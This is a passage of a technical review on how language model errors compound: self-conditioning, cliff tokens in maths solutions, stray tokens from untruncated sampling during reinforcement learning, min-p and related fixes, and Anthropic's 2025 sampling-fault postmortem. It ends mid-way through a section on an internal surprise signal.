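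Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. When Sinha and colleagues required 80% accuracy, DeepSeek-V3 could add at most six values without writing out its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, could add over 100, and GPT-5 could add 2,176.

The researchers also reviewed annotated failures of AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household tasks. These are rough estimates, since someone had to decide case by case what counted as a repeated mistake. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out another limitation, that the running-sum experiment has no outside world. If an agent's mistake has changed a file, deleting the mistake from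 the transcript doesn't restore the file.

### Does reasoning fix it?

Later tests suggest the result for thinking models doesn't extend to harder problems. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) put one or two wrong solutions into the prompt, told the model to check them, and asked for a new solution. It tested 11 reasoning models, and most of the open ones lost around 10 to 20 percentage points on competition mathematics. Qwen3-32B, from the family that had resisted errors in the running sum, dropped from 54.8% to 31.3% on one set of contest problems after seeing one wrong solution. GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on the same set and did not fall on another. The GPT-5 figure is weak evidence because the set has only 13 problems.

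The wrong solutions were generated by a few strong open models, so most of the models tested were shown solutions that another model had produced. These solutions contained full arguments, which give a model more to copy than the numbers in the running-sum history. On an arithmetic puzzle whose solutions can be compared step by step, attempts made after seeing the wrong solution were closer to it in structure than attempts made without it.

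Labelling the solution as wrong did not restore accuracy on most tests. Cheng and colleagues also separately analyzed the replies in which the model itself had correctly identified the solution as wrong. In those replies, two Nvidia Nemotron models recovered most or all of their accuracy, but GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, remained far below its normal level.

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, used errors closer to a model's own. For mathematics and coding, they sampled several answers from the model, took its most common mistake, and presented it either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier answer. Performance fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Repeating the mistake five times instead of once reduced performance by at least another 14%.

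All these experiments insert the error, and inserted errors may not behave like natural ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found that models trained to correct artificial errors were much worse at correcting their own. *HalluHard* (2026) offers a small check on natural errors by measuring what share of the false references in a model's first reply to a research question came back in later turns. The share was 5% for GPT-5 (9% with thinking), 20% for GPT-5.2 (12.5% with thinking) and 4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Thinking had no consistent effect, and most false references did not return.

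### Compounding in sampled text

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) is the closest test to ordinary sampling. Models wrote long factual answers at their standard top-p settings, and a Claude model with web search checked each claim. In Qwen3 models, a claim was more likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim rather than a supported one, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 1.71 in one with 8 billion. Larger models made fewer unsupported claims to begin with. After a supported claim, the chance that the next was unsupported was 74% in the smallest model and 29% in the 8-billion-parameter model. These figures imply that the chance after an unsupported claim was about 80% in the smallest model and 50% in the larger one.

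Neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure detail, so part of this link may reflect the difficulty of the subject and not the influence of the earlier error. Chakrabarti looked only at answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which reduces this problem without removing it. A further experiment gives better evidence that earlier errors cause later ones. After a model began to go wrong, the software lowered the probability of tokens on which the model differed unusually strongly from a larger one. This cut later unsupported claims by 35% to 74%, though some of that reduction could come from the larger model's knowledge.

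This compounding happens even without unlucky draws, since the factor stayed above 1 in a rerun with greedy decoding. The model's uncertainty was a poor guide to how long the disruption lasted. Entropy jumped at the first unsupported claim and fell halfway back within one token, while the disagreement with the larger model took three to five tokens to halve.

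## Single tokens that turn a solvable problem into a failure

A model often gets a problem right on one attempt and wrong on the next, sometimes because of a single token. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) searched for such tokens in models' solutions to mathematics problems. They call a token a cliff if the model's chance of reaching the correct answer falls sharply as soon as the token appears. In the snowballing and self-conditioning experiments, most of the wrong answers were either the model's top choice or inserted by researchers. Ko and colleagues let the models sample normally, so some of their cliffs are tokens drawn by chance.

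### Measuring the chance of success after each token

The researchers gave 230 problems to seven open models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. The set included 100 grade-school word problems from GSM1K, 100 harder competition problems from MATH500, and all 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult American contest for high-school students. Each model wrote one solution per problem at its developer's recommended sampling settings. The researchers kept all 1,610 solutions, right or wrong.

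They then went through every solution one token at a time and had the model finish it 64 times from each position. Each completion is a rollout, and the share of rollouts that end in the correct answer estimates the success probability from that position. If 48 of the 64 are correct, the estimate is 0.75.

Estimating the success probabilities takes a lot of computation. A solution of T tokens has T starting points, and the 64 rollouts from each are on average about half as long as the solution, so the model generates about 64 × T²/2 tokens. For a 500-token solution, that is 8 million. All 1,610 solutions took 4,047 hours of computing on A100 GPUs.

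With only 64 rollouts, the estimate moves up and down by chance, so Ko and colleagues made the required drop depend on the expected noise. If p₁ is the estimate before the token and p₂ the estimate after it, the token is a cliff when

p₁ − p₂ > 0.1 + 1.645 × SE, where SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/64 + p₂(1 − p₂)/64]

SE is the standard error of the difference, or how much the difference typically varies by chance. Suppose 48 of 64 rollouts succeed before a token and 32 of 64 succeed after it, so the estimate falls from 0.75 to 0.50. The standard error is √(0.1875/64 + 0.25/64) = 0.083, and the threshold is 0.1 + 1.645 × 0.083 = 0.236. The drop of 0.25 is just above the threshold. A drop of 0.19 from 0.75 would not count, but a drop from 1.00 to 0.81 would, because estimates near 0 or 1 vary less.

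Ko and colleagues found 709 cliffs in 358 of the solutions. In six of the seven models, cliffs were more common in wrong solutions than in right ones. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest Llama model. In over half of its wrong solutions, the success probability never reached 0.18, the smallest drop that counts as a cliff, so those solutions could not contain one.

### Critical and pivotal tokens

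Two earlier groups had used rollouts to look for decisive tokens. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, defined a critical token as the first one in a wrong solution after which all 64 rollouts fail and success stays below 5% for the rest of the text. In their main example, making the model write "paid" instead of the critical token "owed" greatly improved its chances. They found a critical token in almost all of the 200 wrong solutions they examined, but this follows largely from the definition, since every wrong solution must eventually become hopeless. More surprisingly, the critical token differed from the one human annotators had marked as the error in 65% of grade-school problems and 87% of competition problems. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) defines a pivotal token as one that raises or lowers the success probability by at least 0.2. Such tokens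 are often not mistakes. In one example, two ways of clearing fractions from an equation were equally valid, but the model was more likely to finish correctly with one of them.

The definition of a cliff is meant to improve on both. A model can still have some chance of success after a cliff, so a cliff can mark an earlier point in the decline than a critical token does. The threshold for a cliff also accounts for noise, unlike a fixed threshold of 0.2.

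### An extra factor of 7

One MATH500 problem asks for the sum of the distinct prime factors of a number, where that number is the sum of the positive divisors of 500. The divisors add up to 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13, so the answer is 2 + 3 + 7 + 13 = 25. Llama-3.1-8B reached 1,092 correctly but then factored it as 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13, which equals 2,548. The model added 2, 7 and 13 and answered 22.

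In this solution, the model wrote a 7 where the factorisation needed a 3. The model could still solve the problem before that token, but most rollouts after it ended in a wrong answer. Multiplying the factors together would have exposed the error, but the model continued with the wrong factorisation.

To test whether cliffs cause failures, Ko and colleagues took the wrong solutions that contained at least one cliff and generated new continuations from just before and just after the first one. When starting before the cliff, the model could choose any token, including the same one again. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, 60% of single attempts succeeded when starting before the cliff and 23% when starting after it. This success rate is called pass@1, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

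With the cliff removed, pass@64 was 1.0 for every model and problem set that had cliffs to test. This result is nearly guaranteed, because a cliff requires a success probability of at least about 0.18 beforehand, and at that rate the chance of 64 straight failures is 0.82^64, or about 3 in a million. With the cliff kept, pass@64 averaged 0.86, so for some solutions all 64 attempts failed.

The gap at pass@1 is better evidence because the continuations were new, but its size varied a lot. For Qwen3-4B on GSM1K, pass@1 was 0.38 without the cliff and 0.36 with it, although that comparison had only four solutions.

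### Three types of cliff

Ko and colleagues sorted the cliffs by whether the sampled token was the greedy one and by how uncertain the model was at that position. They set the uncertainty threshold at an entropy of about 0.056 nats, which is the entropy when one token has a probability of 0.99 and one other token has the rest. Below this threshold, the top token always has a probability above 0.99.

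- A **deterministic** cliff is a greedy token at a position below the line.
- An **uncertain** cliff is a greedy token at a position above the line. In the three models for which the researchers measured it, these tokens had an average probability of 56% to 63%.
- A **sampled-off** cliff is a token other than the greedy one, drawn by chance at a position above the line.

| Model | Deterministic cliffs | Uncertain cliffs | Sampled-off cliffs | Sampled-off share of all tokens |
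|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.8% | 41.9% | 28.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.4% | 36.1% | 19.4% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 34.4% | 17.7% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.0% | 28.8% | 62.2% | 3.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.8% | 25.3% | 54.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% | 25.2% | 52.8% | 4.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.2% | 29.8% | 21.4% | 2.7% |

A sampled-off token is about 6 times as likely as the average token to be a cliff in Qwen3-8B, and about 11 times as likely in Llama-3.1-8B. Most sampled-off tokens still do no damage, because they make up 3% to 5% of all tokens and few solutions have more than one or two cliffs.

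A further test on Qwen3-8B supports the idea that sampling caused the drops in success probability. Ko and colleagues took the model's 17 cliff tokens that were not the greedy choice, replaced each with the greedy token, and estimated the success probability again. It rose in 15 cases, stayed the same in one and fell slightly in one.

In both the Qwen and Llama families, larger models have a smaller share of sampled-off cliffs and a larger share of deterministic ones. The researchers conclude that scaling up shifts errors from unlucky draws to mistakes the model makes with near certainty. This conclusion is doubtful because the deterministic cliffs are probably not real.

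### Why a near-certain token cannot be a cliff

Suppose the model gives a token the probability q. The success probability before the draw is an average over everything that could be drawn:

p(before) = q × p(after this token) + (1 − q) × p(after some other token)

Rearranging gives the drop that the token causes:

p(before) − p(after) = (1 − q) × [p(after some other token) − p(after)]

The part in square brackets can't exceed 1, so the drop can't exceed 1 − q. A token with a probability above 0.99 can therefore lower the success probability by less than 0.01, while a cliff requires a drop of at least 0.18. The drop is so small because the estimate before an almost inevitable token already includes any harm the token does.

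The sampling settings strengthen the case. All seven models used top-p truncation, with limits between 0.80 and 0.95. A token with more than 99% of the probability exceeds the limit on its own, so the sampler discards all other tokens, and every rollout from just before that token must start with it. The true drop is therefore zero, and the measured drop must be noise, apart from trivial differences in the length limit.

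Noise can easily produce false cliffs when there are so many tokens to test. If the true success probability stays at 0.5, the difference between two sets of 64 rollouts exceeds the threshold by chance about 3 times in 1,000. At that rate, a 500-token solution would have one or two false cliffs, though the rate is much lower when success is very likely or very unlikely. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) studied this noise in two 8-billion-parameter models answering multiple-choice questions. With few rollouts, the estimates jumped from token to token, but with hundreds, the curve was smooth except at a few points where the likely answer changed suddenly. The researchers concluded that most of the jumps came from sampling noise, not from the model's sensitivity to each token.

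Other results in Ko and colleagues' study fit this explanation. When they raised the fixed part of the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2, the number of cliffs fell from 709 to 202, so most were near the original threshold. When they compared the success probability only at every fourth token, they found just 41% of the cliffs. They attribute this to quick recoveries between the measured points, but a false drop would also vanish at the next measurement. The three models with the highest shares of deterministic cliffs (Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B) had smaller pass@1 gaps in the deletion test than the Llama models on both GSM1K and MATH500.

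The deterministic cliffs can be used to estimate roughly how many of the other cliffs are false alarms. Qwen3-8B had 46 deterministic cliffs, and 69.1% of all its tokens were deterministic. If false alarms are equally common among other tokens, about 2 of its 17 sampled-off cliffs and 19 of its 33 uncertain ones are false. That leaves about 15 real sampled-off cliffs and 14 real uncertain ones. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-8B leaves 65 sampled-off cliffs and 20 uncertain ones. By this estimate, chance draws caused about half of the real cliffs in Qwen3-8B and three-quarters in Llama-3.1-8B, far more than the published shares suggest. The estimate is crude because uncertain tokens may tend to appear while the outcome is still open, which could make false alarms more common among them.

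The effect of scale also looks different when the deterministic cliffs are left out. The sampled-off share is then 68% in all three Llama models, and it falls from 40% in the smallest Qwen model to 34% in the largest. These data therefore provide little evidence that unlucky draws matter less as models grow, at least up to 8 billion parameters.

Ko and colleagues treat deterministic cliffs as genuine partly because the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B chose the same token at 44 of the 46 positions in Qwen3-8B. They attribute this agreement to a bias shared by the model family. But two related models will usually agree wherever one of them is almost certain, whether or not the token is harmful.

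### Harmful draws were not very improbable

Another kind of cliff in the classification is a non-greedy token at a position where the model is nearly certain. This kind is the most relevant to sampling errors, since the token has a probability of at most 1%, or a surprisal of at least 4.6 nats. Ko and colleagues found only six, three each in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, and left them out of the analysis.

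They attribute the small number to the rarity of such draws, but truncation is probably the more important reason. Without it, a model that writes hundreds of near-certain tokens per solution would occasionally draw a token from the last 1% of probability. With top-p at 0.95 or lower, the sampler should never draw one. The six exceptions may come from small numerical differences between the probabilities used for the draw and those the software recorded.

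The sampled-off cliffs are much less extreme, with an average probability of 20% in Llama-3.1-8B and 29% in Qwen3-0.6B. A token with a probability of 20% has a surprisal of only 1.6 nats. These tokens were plausible second choices that led to worse outcomes, so a detector that flagged only very surprising tokens would miss most of them.

It would also raise many false alarms. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* estimates the chance of success after each token of a GPT-4o solution, using 529 rollouts per token. Many tokens with a probability below 10% barely changed that chance. The two that changed it most were both above 10%. Success became likely when the sampler picked "negative" (31%) over the greedy token "product" (66%). A later draw of "(a)" (12%) over "(b)" (88%) put the solution at risk again.

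Many low-probability tokens are harmless choices of wording, but together they carry some information about whether a solution is correct. *Filtered Reasoning Score* used the average probability of the least likely tokens in a solution as a measure of confidence. This measure separated right from wrong solutions best when the average covered the lowest 10% of tokens, and including tokens beyond the lowest 15% made the separation worse.

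Some unlikely tokens are useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) compared candidate tokens that had a probability below 10% during training. Words that open a new line of thought, such as "wait" and "perhaps", had a consistently higher average probability than irrelevant ones such as "cost" and "fine". A low probability cut-off can therefore remove many of the irrelevant words and keep most of the useful ones, although these are averages, so the two groups may overlap.

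Truncation is often absent during reinforcement learning, and *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) notes that models then sample from the full vocabulary. In the study, Claude Opus 5.5 marked local errors in rewarded solutions by a small Qwen model. At each checkpoint, between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens were part of these errors. Because the reward depended on the final answer, which was correct despite the errors, training reinforced the faulty tokens along with the good ones.

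### Recovery after a cliff

Of the 358 solutions with at least one cliff, 116 (32.4%) still reached the correct answer. This share rose with model size, from 28% to 52% in the Qwen models and from 23% to 35% in the Llama models. Almost half of the 358 had more than one cliff.

Qwen3-4B recovered from two cliffs in its solution to the first AIME problem. The success probability fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at the first cliff, climbed to 0.44, and then fell to 0.16 at the second. The model then wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic, and the success probability rose to 0.80, higher than before the first cliff. It repaired the problem using the original question and its own working as evidence. Neither cliff was part of the calculation error in the text, the number 443.

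The 32.4% figure does not measure how often this happens. After a cliff that leaves a success probability of 0.34, the model should still answer correctly about a third of the time, and some of those successes require only a better choice at a later step, not a correction. False cliffs also raise the figure because they include solutions that had nothing to recover from. Larger models may have done better because they corrected more errors or because their success probability was higher to begin with.

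Length limits also make the curves harder to interpret. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, examined sudden rises in success, which people often read as breakthroughs in reasoning. When rollouts from one model were limited to 1,024 reasoning tokens, several apparent breakthroughs came partway through the solution. With a limit of 4,096, the model solved the same problems from just the first 16 tokens of its solution. The rises had marked where the remaining work began to fit within the limit. Ko and colleagues stopped AIME rollouts at 4,096 tokens, so part of a rise in those solutions could have the same cause. A token that starts a valid but longer method could also look like a cliff. This is less of a concern for the grade-school problems because their solutions are much shorter.

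### Training on single tokens

Ko and colleagues also tested whether models could learn to avoid cliffs. They adapted direct preference optimization, or DPO, a training method that uses pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In their version, Cliff-DPO, each pair is just two tokens at the same position: the cliff and an alternative that does not cause one. To find alternatives, they ran 64 rollouts for each of the model's ten most probable candidates. The loss for one pair is

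loss = −log σ(r(alternative) − r(cliff)), with r(token) = 0.1 × log(new probability / original probability)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the alternative gains probability relative to the cliff, and no other token in the solution contributes to the loss. The training pairs came from GSM8K, an older set of grade-school problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on each type of cliff.

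| Model and test | Before | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.2 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 83.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.8 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 39.3 | 41.5 | 44.5 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 25.4 | 26.6 | 27.9 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 61.5 | 63.7 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MATH500 | 51.6 | 51.9 | 53.7 | 54.9 |

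Training on uncertain and sampled-off cliffs helped more than training on deterministic ones in every comparison. Ko and colleagues explain that it is hard to move a model away from a token it is 99.9% sure of. If deterministic cliffs are mostly noise, the model also had little to learn from them.

Part of the other two types' advantage came from having several times more pairs. When the researchers gave each type the same number of training tokens, the gaps shrank. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.0% with either of the other types and 82.1% with deterministic cliffs. Llama-3.2-1B did best with deterministic cliffs, scoring 41.5%.

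It is also unclear how the training helped. Llama-3.1-8B became slightly more accurate, but on cliffs from problems outside the training set, its average probability for sampled-off tokens fell only from 20.1% to 20.0% after training on that type.

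## Stray characters in reasoning traces and in a deployed service

The damaging draws in Ko and colleagues' solutions were mostly plausible second choices. When sampling is not truncated, as is common in reinforcement learning, the sampler sometimes draws a token unrelated to the text. An appendix to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* describes such draws in ZAYA1-8B, a small reasoning model from Zyphra, an AI company in San Francisco.

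Zyphra calls these stray characters gibberish, which it defines as brief, recoverable runs of seemingly random tokens that interrupt the model's reasoning. The definition excludes repetition, numerical faults and corruption of the key–value cache, because models generally don't recover from those. Because the definition requires recovery, the study can't show how often models recover from random tokens. If a model didn't recover, its trace (the reasoning it writes before its answer) might count as a different kind of failure.

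### What follows the stray token

The appendix shows seven traces, all apparently from puzzles about brackets in logical expressions. These are two of them.

| Text before | Stray token | Text after |
|---|---|---|
| "Then outer parentheses" | 隼, the Chinese character for "falcon" | "might not be needed. Thus we have outer parentheses around the" |
| "parentheses open and close on a level containing" | 磁, the Chinese character for "magnetic" | "? Possibly they just open parentheses for each underscore" |

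In the first trace, the sentence continues as if the character were absent. In the second, the model writes a question mark and starts a new sentence, so "containing" never gets a sensible object. Zyphra judges that the continuations mostly ignore the stray token. The model gets back on topic, and none of the seven continuations mentions a strange character.

In four of the seven traces, a question mark comes directly after the stray token. This could be a weak reaction to the token, but the model also writes question marks and "Actually" elsewhere in the same traces, and the excerpts are too short to tell. Zyphra stopped generation around each flagged token, so the traces also don't show whether the model would have reached the right answer.

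### The detection rule

Zyphra found these tokens with a rule from *CWM* (2025), the technical report on an open Meta model for writing code. The rule flags a token that is both very improbable at its position and rare in general.

To count as improbable, a token's log-probability must be more than 2 nats below what it would be if every token were equally likely. With V tokens in the vocabulary, equal chances give each one a probability of 1/V, so the condition is

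ln p < −ln V − 2, which is the same as p < 1/(7.39 × V)

ZAYA1-8B has a vocabulary of 262,272 tokens, so the cut-off is a log probability of −12.48 − 2 = −14.48, or a probability of about 5.2 × 10^−7 (1 in 1.9 million). For CWM, with 128,256 tokens, the cut-off is about 1 in 950,000.

Entropy cannot exceed ln V, so any flagged token has an excess surprise of at least 2 nats, even at a position where the model assigns every token equal probability. At a more typical position with an entropy of 2 nats, the excess surprise would be at least 12.5 nats.

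The rule judges how rare a token is in general by its number in the vocabulary, because tokenizers of this kind give rare tokens high numbers. In CWM, the number had to be above 100,000, which covers the last 22% of the vocabulary. Meta's researchers tuned the thresholds to avoid false alarms, and the combined rule worked better than detectors based on probability and position alone. However, it misses common English words that appear in absurd places.

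Meta's researchers used the rule to discard every training answer that contained a flagged token. Zyphra uses it as a metric but considers the threshold somewhat arbitrary and the rule not precise or sensitive enough to decide which answers earn a reward.

### Many tiny probabilities

Tokens that each have a probability below 1 in 1.9 million can still matter because the vocabulary contains so many of them. If 20,000 tokens each have a probability of 1 in 10 million at some position, the chance of drawing one of them is 1 in 500.

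In one stage of ZAYA1-8B's training, responses ran to around 50,000 tokens. At that length, if each token had an average chance of 1 in 225,000 of being a stray one, 20% of responses would contain at least one stray token.

To check the cause, Zyphra recorded the three most probable tokens at each step. Where the sampler had drawn gibberish, the top token was a sensible continuation, most often "the". In a trace about a difficult drawing puzzle, the sampler picked a Tibetan character although any of the top three tokens would have fitted. At flagged positions, the top three tokens had a median combined probability of 0.7. Entropy spiked around the flagged token and was already higher than normal in the text before it, perhaps because the problems were hard.

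Zyphra concludes that the sampler picked the strange characters by chance from the many tokens in the tail, and that the model did not favour any particular one. The greedy token would have been fine. The evidence that the top tokens were sensible is direct, but the size of the far tail is less certain, because the 0.3 probability left after the top three also includes the fourth and fifth choices, which may have been good words.

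### What min-p removes

Zyphra addressed this with min-p sampling, which excludes tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. Setting that fraction to 10^−5 reduced flagged responses from 19.9% to 0.1% in the most degraded test version of the model.

A flagged token has a probability below 5.2 × 10^−7, so it can pass this filter only where the top token has a probability below about 5.2%. Such positions are uncommon, even in text where the model is unsure, so a large drop is almost guaranteed.

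The 0.1% is also a share of *flagged* responses, and neither the detector nor the filter would catch an absurd token with a probability of 1 in 50,000, which is too likely for both. Zyphra doesn't say whether the filter improved the model's answers. Still, the filter takes little compute and removes very little. When the top token has a probability of 40%, it discards only tokens with probabilities below 1 in 250,000.

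### How training can reinforce a stray token

A stray token that the model ignores looks harmless, but Zyphra found that training can reinforce it when the trace earns a reward.

For most of ZAYA1-8B's reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and each answer received a score called an advantage:

advantage = (r − m) / m

Here r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and m is the average of r over the 16 answers. If four are right, m is 0.25, so each right answer scores 3 and each wrong one −1. If only one is right, that answer scores 15. Training makes every token in a right answer more likely, in proportion to the answer's score, so it reinforces a stray character especially strongly when the character appears in the only correct answer to a hard problem.

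Unlikely tokens get larger updates than likely ones. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the size of a token's update depends on 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so a stray character gets nearly the full update and a near-certain word gets almost none. Rewarding one unlikely token can also raise the probability of others that the sampler never drew, according to *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026).

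In a simplified example, the top token has a probability of 0.9, thousands of tail tokens share the other 0.1, and training adjusts the scores directly. Rewarding one tail token raises its score by, say, 0.1 and lowers the top token's by 0.09, while the other scores barely change. After the softmax, the rewarded token becomes 20% more likely and every other tail token becomes 8% more likely. The chance of drawing a tail token next time rises from 10% to 10.8%.

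If a stray token makes no difference to whether an answer is right, it should also appear in wrong answers, where training makes it less likely, so these pushes should roughly cancel over many answers. For gibberish to grow, some tokens must happen to appear more often in right answers, or the training method must treat gains and losses differently. *CWM* describes a pattern that fits this. Gibberish usually lowered rewards and declined early in training, but it could increase later when training reinforced some successful answers containing it, especially in long software-engineering tasks. Rejecting flagged answers stopped the increase. These observations are better evidence than the argument alone, although neither company gives figures for the growth.

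### Reducing the reward for surprising tokens

Throwing out whole answers wastes good reasoning, and leaving all unlikely tokens out of training has its own cost. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* reports that excluding low-probability tokens made models perform worse. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* proposes a milder method called TACO, which gives surprising tokens less credit for a correct answer. Its risk score is excess surprise minus a constant:

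risk = (S − H) − ln(1/α)

A token with a risk of zero or less keeps its full credit. Above zero, the software multiplies the credit by

weight = 1 − λ(1 − e^(−risk))

The settings α and λ are both between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, a name drawn from 1,000 equally likely ones has a risk of −2.3 and keeps full credit. A token with the same 0.1% probability has a risk of 4.6 and keeps about half its credit if the only alternative is a token with a probability of 99.9%. TACO doesn't change the penalties for tokens in wrong answers, so a stray token that appears equally often in right and wrong answers should become less likely over time.

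Compared with standard training, TACO raised average accuracy over eight benchmarks from 28.6% to 31.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 40.6% to 43.8% for a 4-billion-parameter one. TACO targets all kinds of local errors, including wrong calculations, so these gains don't show how much harm stray characters were doing.

### Min-p replay

Using min-p during training can create a mismatch between the probabilities used by two programs. The inference engine generates the answers, and the trainer recalculates their probabilities and updates the weights. If min-p discards tokens that hold 1% of the probability, the engine rescales the rest, so a probability of 0.396 becomes 0.400. A trainer that doesn't account for the filter still uses 0.396. Such differences are tiny at one position but add up over thousands of tokens.

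The trainer could apply min-p itself, but it rounds numbers differently from the engine, so the two may keep different tokens near the cut-off. Zyphra therefore recommends min-p replay, in which the engine records which tokens it kept and the trainer rescales over the same set, but gives no test results for it. Zyphra does something similar with the choice of which parts of the network process each token, and calls that the most important change for stable training in this type of model.

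In *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead had each program apply min-p separately, with an even smaller fraction of about 2.3 × 10^−6. If the engine draws a token that the trainer has discarded, the answer drops out of the update. They reported stable training on mathematics problems.

They cut the tail because of the rounding differences. They proved that if no score differs by more than ε between the two programs, a token's log-probability differs by at most about 2ε(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. That limit is close to zero for near-certain tokens and highest in the tail, but it barely distinguishes gibberish from ordinary words, since a word with a probability of 10% already has 90% of the maximum. A more specific argument is that, among rare tokens, the engine is more likely to draw those whose probability it has overestimated, so the errors tend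 to go in one direction and accumulate.

### Two faults in Claude

In August 2025, strange characters reached users of Claude, a much larger system. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), published on September 17, describes two separate faults in how Claude models selected tokens and explains the causes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) gives the dates of the output corruption for each model.

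| | Output corruption | Top-k compiler fault |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
| Dates in 2025 | August 25–28 for the Opus models, August 25–September 2 for Sonnet 4 | From late August; fixes on September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 |
| Cause | Wrong server configuration | Compiler bug exposed by new sampling code |
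| Effect | Very unsuitable tokens received high probabilities | The most probable token could disappear from the candidates |

The output corruption produced the stray characters. A performance optimisation on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English replies and obvious syntax errors in code. Unlike ZAYA1-8B's gibberish, these tokens did not come from unlucky draws, and the rule from *CWM* would miss them if the software logged the corrupted probabilities. A test for unexpected characters would still work, and Anthropic added such tests to its deployment process.

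The top-k fault, by contrast, removed good tokens. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to risk mistakes only among the least probable of these, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. If a token with a probability of 98% is dropped, an alternative's probability can rise from 0.5% to 25%. A workaround from December 2024 hid the bug until Anthropic removed the workaround on August 26. The company later switched to an exact method. Anthropic's public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the fault from August 26 to September 5 for Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4, although McAllister says engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

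Anthropic's tests did not catch the decline that users reported. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation, from its postmortem, that this was partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes." The remark applies to all the faults described in the postmortem, and Anthropic gives no recovery rate. The company also blamed evaluations that were not sensitive enough, and its privacy controls kept engineers from examining many of the affected conversations.

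The explanation is plausible for tests that grade only the final answer. A ZAYA1-8B trace with a stray character can still earn its reward, and a model that continues after a stray Thai word can likewise get full marks on these tests, even though users see the word.

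## A measured internal signal of surprise

After most of its stray characters, ZAYA1-8B continued writing normally, and its text doesn't show whether the characters changed anything inside the network. Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for such a change in Llama-3.1-70B, an open Meta model with 80 layers. They studied both the base version, which is trained only to predict text, and the instruct version, which Meta trained further to act as an assistant. They found an internal signal that tracks how surprising the latest token was. Altering this signal also changed the model's uncertainty about the next token.

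In the main test, the experimenters picked the unlikely tokens from the model's own distribution, so the test is a close substitute for ordinary sampling.

### Lower entropy on a model's own text

The researchers first compared the model's entropy while it wrote its own reply with its entropy on text from other sources. Entropy was three to four times lower on its own text, with the same pattern in several model families. The gap was larger in bigger models and grew over the stages of training that turn a base model into an assistant. Two training methods were enough to produce it: imitation of example replies, and the direct preference optimization that Ko and colleagues adapted for their cliffs. Neither requires the model to write replies during training.

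Such a gap could have many causes. For example, a model's own text consists mostly of tokens it rated as likely, and it may also be more formulaic than human text. To isolate the effect of a single unlikely token, Asvin G. and Lindsey had to change one token and keep everything else the same.

### Changing one token

The test has four steps.

1. Fix a context and record H, the entropy of the model's distribution for the next token.
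2. Take a token from one of twenty ranks in that distribution, starting with the greedy token, append it to the context and record its surprisal S.
3. Run the network on the longer text and record H′, the entropy of the new distribution.
4. Go back to the original context and repeat with the next rank.

In one of the contexts, the greedy token is "were", "lived" is another high-ranking choice, and "built" is more surprising but still plausible. The text before the token is always the same, so any difference between the twenty values of H′ comes from the token. In Zyphra's logs of ordinary sampling, the effect of the token can't be separated from the effect of the text before it, because entropy was already high before the stray characters.

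Asvin G. and Lindsey ran the test in three settings. In the first, the instruct model received 20 chat prompts, and the appended token was the first token of its reply. In the second, the instruct model received 50 passages of web text without chat formatting, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. In the third, the base model received the same kind of web text.

### The entropy-response equation

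In all three settings, a straight line described the results approximately:

ΔH/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

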